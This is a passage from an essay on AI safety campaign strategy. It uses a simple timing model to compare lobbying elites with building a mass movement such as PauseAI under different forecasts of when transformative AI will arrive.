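With a median of three years until transformative AI, elite persuasion and a mass movement can have almost the same chance of success, because the movement's policy lasts longer but usually comes too late. Suppose elite persuasion wins a policy in six months, with a half-life of fifteen months (*d* = 0.5, *h* = 1.25). It has a 0.89 chance of winning in time, and the policy then has a 0.29 chance of lasting long enough, which gives 0.26 overall. Now suppose a movement needs five years but wins a policy with a half-life of ten years (*d* = 5, *h* = 10). Its chance of winning in time is only 0.31, but the policy then has a 0.77 chance of lasting long enough, which gives 0.24 overall.

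| Median years until AI (*m*) | Elite persuasion (*d* = 0.5, *h* = 1.25) | New movement (*d* = 5, *h* = 10) | Movement with a head start (*d* = 2, *h* = 10) | Movement whose wins fade (*d* = 5, *h* = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.11 |

The one-year row roughly matches the forecast of a superhuman researcher in 2027, and the six-year row matches the later Metaculus date. The twenty-year row is a little shorter than the expert panel's forecast. Elite persuasion and a new movement tie when the median time to transformative AI is about three years and two months, which puts it in early 2030. Expecting AI before 2030 therefore doesn't settle the choice. On these assumptions, someone who expects it in late 2029 should be nearly indifferent, while someone who expects it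 in 2027 should strongly prefer elite persuasion. For a movement with a head start, the tie comes at about nineteen months, or mid-2028.

All the values of *d* and *h* are assumptions. The fifteen months come from a single case, Biden's executive order on AI, which lasted slightly less than that. Florida's gun law took weeks and the slave-trade campaign took two decades, so the movement's five years could easily be three or eight. Ten years is a guess about how long a law lasts when organised supporters defend it. Parliament never lifted its ban on the slave trade, but the British net-zero target is already in doubt after seven years.

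The half-life of what elites grant is probably the least certain input. If persuasion produced something as durable as Britain's AI Security Institute, which has survived a change of governing party, a half-life of five years might be more realistic. With a three-year median, the chance for elite persuasion would then be 0.56, higher than for any movement in the table. Persuasion would still be quick, and its results would no longer vanish with the next president. But the institute has little power over AI companies, so setting it up didn't require defeating them.

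The risk of repeal isn't constant, either. An order usually survives while the president who signed it stays in office and is most at risk when the other party takes over. If Trump signed an order in mid-2027 and his successor revoked it immediately on taking office in January 2029, the chance that it would be in force when AI arrived would be 0.48 with a one-year median, compared with 0.39 under a steady half-life. With a three-year median, it would be 0.28 compared with 0.26. Assuming a steady half-life therefore slightly understates the case for elite persuasion when AI is very near, and makes little difference otherwise.

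### Chances of winning and the strength of the policy

The table assumes that each campaign wins, so every number in it has to be multiplied by that campaign's chance of winning, which nobody knows. With a one-year median, a new movement would have to be about fourteen times as likely to win as the lobbyists to make up for being late, which is impossible if the lobbyists' chance is more than about 7 per cent. With a three-year median, it would need about the same chance as the lobbyists. With a twenty-year median, it could be nearly five times less likely to win and still do as well.

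Suppose a donor is choosing between lobbyists with a 50 per cent chance of getting some policy and a new movement with a 10 per cent chance. With a median timeline of three years, the lobbyists' overall chance is 0.13 and the movement's is 0.02. With a median of twenty years, both are about 0.03. Most movements fail, and long timelines favour them much less once the chance of failure is included.

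The model also wrongly treats all policies as equally good, so a pledge to hire an auditor counts as much as an enforceable treaty to stop training more powerful AI. Lobbyists can win quickly partly because they often ask governments and companies for small concessions. If a new movement were as likely to win as the lobbyists and its policy were twenty times as valuable, it would be the better choice even at a one-year median. A movement with a head start would need a policy only about twice as valuable, since the lobbyists' advantage in the table is then less than two to one. But nobody has a good way to measure how much a particular law would improve safety, so campaigners can always assume a value large enough to justify what they already wanted to do.

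### Leong's nineteen years

In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out, Chris Leong warned in *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?* that the time for useful recruiting into AI safety might run out long before transformative AI arrives. He imagined someone starting a local group, spending two years developing good programmes and two more expanding them, then running the group for five. Its members would take another five years to become capable researchers and then do five years of useful research. That adds up to nineteen years, so recruiters might have to hurry even if researchers still had time.

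A payoff nineteen years away has about a 1 per cent chance of coming before transformative AI if the median estimate for AI's arrival is three years away, and slightly better than an even chance if it is twenty years away. But the nineteen years run to the end of the last group's research, and the first members to go through a finished programme would be capable after about seven. The example also concerns training safety researchers, which takes much longer than learning to run a local campaign group. Da Rui and Fournes report that people who attended a PauseAI conference in Brussels founded a Belgian branch within weeks.

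Some readers thought Leong was too late. Thomas Woodside replied that short timelines would mean the crunch had already passed, and that if AI were five years away, recruiting undergraduates would not matter at all. He added that talking to executives, policymakers and established researchers would have a different timeline. This resembles the timing argument for elites, and it is convincing for anyone choosing between recruiting students and persuading a minister. It is weaker against a mass movement, because adult volunteers can vote, write to their representatives and march without first finishing a degree.

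Another reader, Aaron Scher, thought a sudden advance in AI might cause a panic, and that having good arguments ready would help turn it into useful action. Preparing arguments takes far less effort than building a movement. A campaigner who doubts that any movement can grow in time could still prepare them, and so could an expert who never attends protests.

Leong also gave a reason to keep planning for long timelines even if short ones are likely: most of humanity's chance of surviving might lie in futures where AI takes longer, so effort might do more good there. thezvi calls any plan bad if it relies on having more time than 2027 allows, or on the crucial events happening in 2027. Someone who thinks medians of one year and twenty years are equally plausible can average those two rows of the table. Elite persuasion then scores 0.23, a new movement 0.15 and a movement with a head start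 0.27. The movement with a head start scores highest because it does tolerably in both cases, while each of the others does very badly in one.

### Is the existing movement far enough along?

Much therefore depends on whether today's AI movement resembles the new one in the table or the one with a head start. Da Rui and Fournes wrote in mid-2026 that PauseAI could reach critical mass in two to three years, or between mid-2028 and mid-2029. If the median arrival time for transformative AI is three years from December 2026, PauseAI has a roughly 56 to 71 per cent chance of reaching critical mass first. If the median is one year, the chance is 18 to 35 per cent. PauseAI would still have to win a policy after reaching critical mass, so by its own plan, winning one within two years would require unusual luck.

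Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, said he was more than 80 per cent confident of building "a large, aligned and effective movement in under two years" with ten times the money, which would be about $2 million a year based on PauseAI's past spending. His estimate doesn't cover whether the movement would change any policy. He made it in an appeal for donations, when the group had only four months of money left.

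He and da Rui expect recruitment to compound, because each organiser trains others. They report that about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer, more than PauseAI as a whole could take in, and that its French branch had started ten local groups in about half a year. If they are right that a lack of staff held PauseAI back more than a lack of interest did, money could help the movement reach critical mass sooner. The doubling rates of the London marches fit either a fast or a slow forecast.

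Their stronger argument is that a sudden event may open a policy window, but only a movement that has already built its capacity can use it. The fast campaigns mostly support this, since the abolitionists of 1787 had the Quakers' network and the websites of 2012 had their own readers. Florida fits less well because its student activists organised after the shooting. On this view, progress over the five years in the table would be uneven. A prepared movement might have nothing to show for four of those years and then win in a month, so preparation would be worthwhile even without steady, visible progress.

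PauseAI has had some chances to show this. Before mid-2026, it had used its rapid-response system once, when Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos model. Many volunteers said the message sent through it helped them understand and explain the news, which is a modest, non-political result. The break-in at Hugging Face that summer then brought in recruits but no large crowd. Either PauseAI did not yet have the capacity to use an opportunity, as da Rui and Fournes would say, or the event did not create one. Supporters of an early start can attribute every missed opportunity to a lack of preparation, so their argument is hard to test until a well-funded movement misses one too.

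Da Rui and Fournes also warn that waiting makes the work harder. Governments are building AI into public services and defence, which makes them reluctant to act against the companies that supply it, and those companies already lobby heavily. If they are right, *d* grows the longer a movement delays. This is a reason to start now, but it applies to lobbying as well, because an official who depends on an AI company will be harder to persuade in private.

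They concede that countries agreed on earlier moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without a strong political constituency behind them, which supports focusing on elites. But they think AI is different because companies and governments have much more to gain from continuing. That seems right, since hardly anyone was making much money from human cloning and officials could ban it without much resistance.

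### Demands that go out of date

Leicht thinks a movement may win a policy that is no longer useful. In September 2025 he gave two examples of demands that would have become outdated: a pause at the level of GPT-4 and rules that apply above a fixed amount of training computation. A movement can't drop such a demand as quickly as experts can, because people join for a specific demand and often feel betrayed when it changes.

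He compares AI with road safety, where campaigners can count deaths. If seat belts are no longer the best way to reduce deaths, supporters can see why they should now ask for safer cars or lower speed limits. The public has no comparable figure showing whether the risk of an AI catastrophe has fallen, so supporters have no obvious way to tell whether a change in demands is sensible or means giving in.

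The model can include this objection by giving demands a half-life. If a demand made today has an even chance of being useless in three years, and the median forecast for AI is also three years, the chance of having a policy that is both in force and still useful when AI arrives falls from 0.26 to 0.18 for elite persuasion and from 0.24 to 0.04 for a new movement. The new movement loses more because its demand takes five years to be adopted. A movement with a head start falls from 0.48 to 0.17, about level with elite persuasion. Of all the objections to a movement, this one probably weakens the case most on short timelines, because the technology changes fastest in those years.

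But not every demand would become outdated that fast. PauseAI's demand for a halt does not refer to any one model. Da Rui and Fournes say that a movement needs a single clear demand, but that they would support a better measure if one emerged. Leicht would reply that their supporters might not follow. Campaigners can also ask for a body with the power to change the rules, though this is harder to fit on a placard than a pause. Britain's Climate Change Act gave ministers a power of this kind, which let them tighten its target later without a new Act.

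Leicht also worries that a movement could harm the experts who are already making progress. He argues that few people know the case for AI safety in detail, so most would judge the field by a noisy protest. Opponents could then blame think tanks for whatever the protesters did, especially if the same donors paid for both. He accepts that radical groups sometimes help moderate ones, but says this works only when the public can easily tell them apart.

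How much this matters depends on the deadline. Suppose a movement reduced the lobbyists' chance of success by a third, and the two would otherwise be equally likely to win. With a one-year median, the lobbyists would lose 0.13 and a new movement could contribute at most 0.03, so the movement would do net harm. With a twenty-year median, the lobbyists would lose only 0.02 and the movement could contribute up to 0.28. Leicht's warning therefore applies most to the people who expect AI soonest, who are often also the most eager for a mass movement.

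The damage he predicted has not been obvious since he wrote. Even after the petrol bomb attack of April 2026, Britain's prime minister listened to his AI experts, and the heads of the leading companies called for slower development. But the movement was still too small for most people to have heard of it. A larger movement would test his prediction better and would be harder to undo.

Leicht instead proposes narrow groups, each speaking for one constituency such as artists or young people. Groups like these can organise faster than a general movement because they start with a shared grievance, and they helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws in four weeks. They would be more useful for blocking a bad law than for winning a treaty on superintelligence, which no single constituency has a special reason to demand.

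### When the routes affect each other and the deadline

The example so far assumes that the deadline and the two routes don't affect one another, but they can. Advances in AI may speed up recruitment. PauseAI's sign-ups jumped during the alarming summer of 2026, and faster progress would probably bring more periods like it. If the time a movement needs shrank in proportion to the median, from five years at *m* = 3 to twenty months at *m* = 1, a new movement's chance with a one-year median would be 0.29 instead of 0.03.

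That would put a new movement much closer to the 0.39 for elite persuasion, but the assumption is generous. Public alarm can make people join faster, but the next president will still take office in January 2029, and auditors will still need time to learn their work. Alarm may also help lobbyists, since frightened ministers are more willing to meet them. Da Rui and Fournes expect AI companies to use their own systems to shape public debate, so the AI progress that brings in volunteers could also strengthen the movement's opponents.

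Timelines get longer if companies or governments act together to limit the pace of AI development, as thezvi points out. The AI Futures forecasts assume that companies go as fast as they technically can, so they would no longer hold if someone slowed the companies down. If an agreement won by elites stopped progress for two years and companies then resumed their former pace, a new movement's chance would rise from 0.24 to 0.38 with a three-year median, and from 0.03 to 0.11 with a one-year median. If the whole industry instead copied Anthropic's six-week delay, the chance with a three-year median would rise by less than 0.01.

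A two-year halt might delay transformative AI by less than two years. If chip makers kept working during the halt, AI companies would end it with far more computing power and could recover some of the lost progress. A halt might also calm the public and slow recruitment. Still, the extra time is the best reason for people who believe in movements to want the lobbyists to win something soon. Experts have a similar reason to want a movement to succeed, because a treaty it made possible would give them more time to work out what the rules should say.

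Da Rui and Fournes make a similar point about the conditions for a pause. They think it needs five things:

- a public mandate that politicians can see;
- agreement among experts and leaders that pausing is responsible;
- political will in several major powers;
- a technical plan for carrying it out;
- people ready to act when a crisis opens a window.

Da Rui and Fournes assign the first, third and last to movements like their own and leave the other two mostly to experts and policy organisations. This division fits what happened in Brussels and in the British Parliament, where briefings won sympathy but the sympathisers had no reason to take political risks. They add that a politician who privately agrees can quietly back down under pressure from lobbyists unless voters are watching.

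Some of that benefit appears in the model. Suppose lobbyists win a policy six months from now, and it has a half-life of fifteen months. Two years from now, a movement becomes strong enough to defend the policy, and if it has survived until then, its half-life rises to ten years. If the median time until AI arrives is three years, the movement raises the chance that the policy is in force at that point from 0.26 to 0.39. If the median is one year, the chance rises only from 0.39 to 0.43, because AI has usually arrived before the movement is ready. The movement in this example only has to defend an existing policy, which is much easier than getting a new law through Congress.

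The movement's members have to want to defend what the lobbyists won. Extinction Rebellion's co-founder claimed credit for Britain's net-zero target but rejected the target. People who joined a movement to stop the development of superintelligence might also reject a law that only makes companies hire auditors, and not protest when a new government proposes to repeal it.
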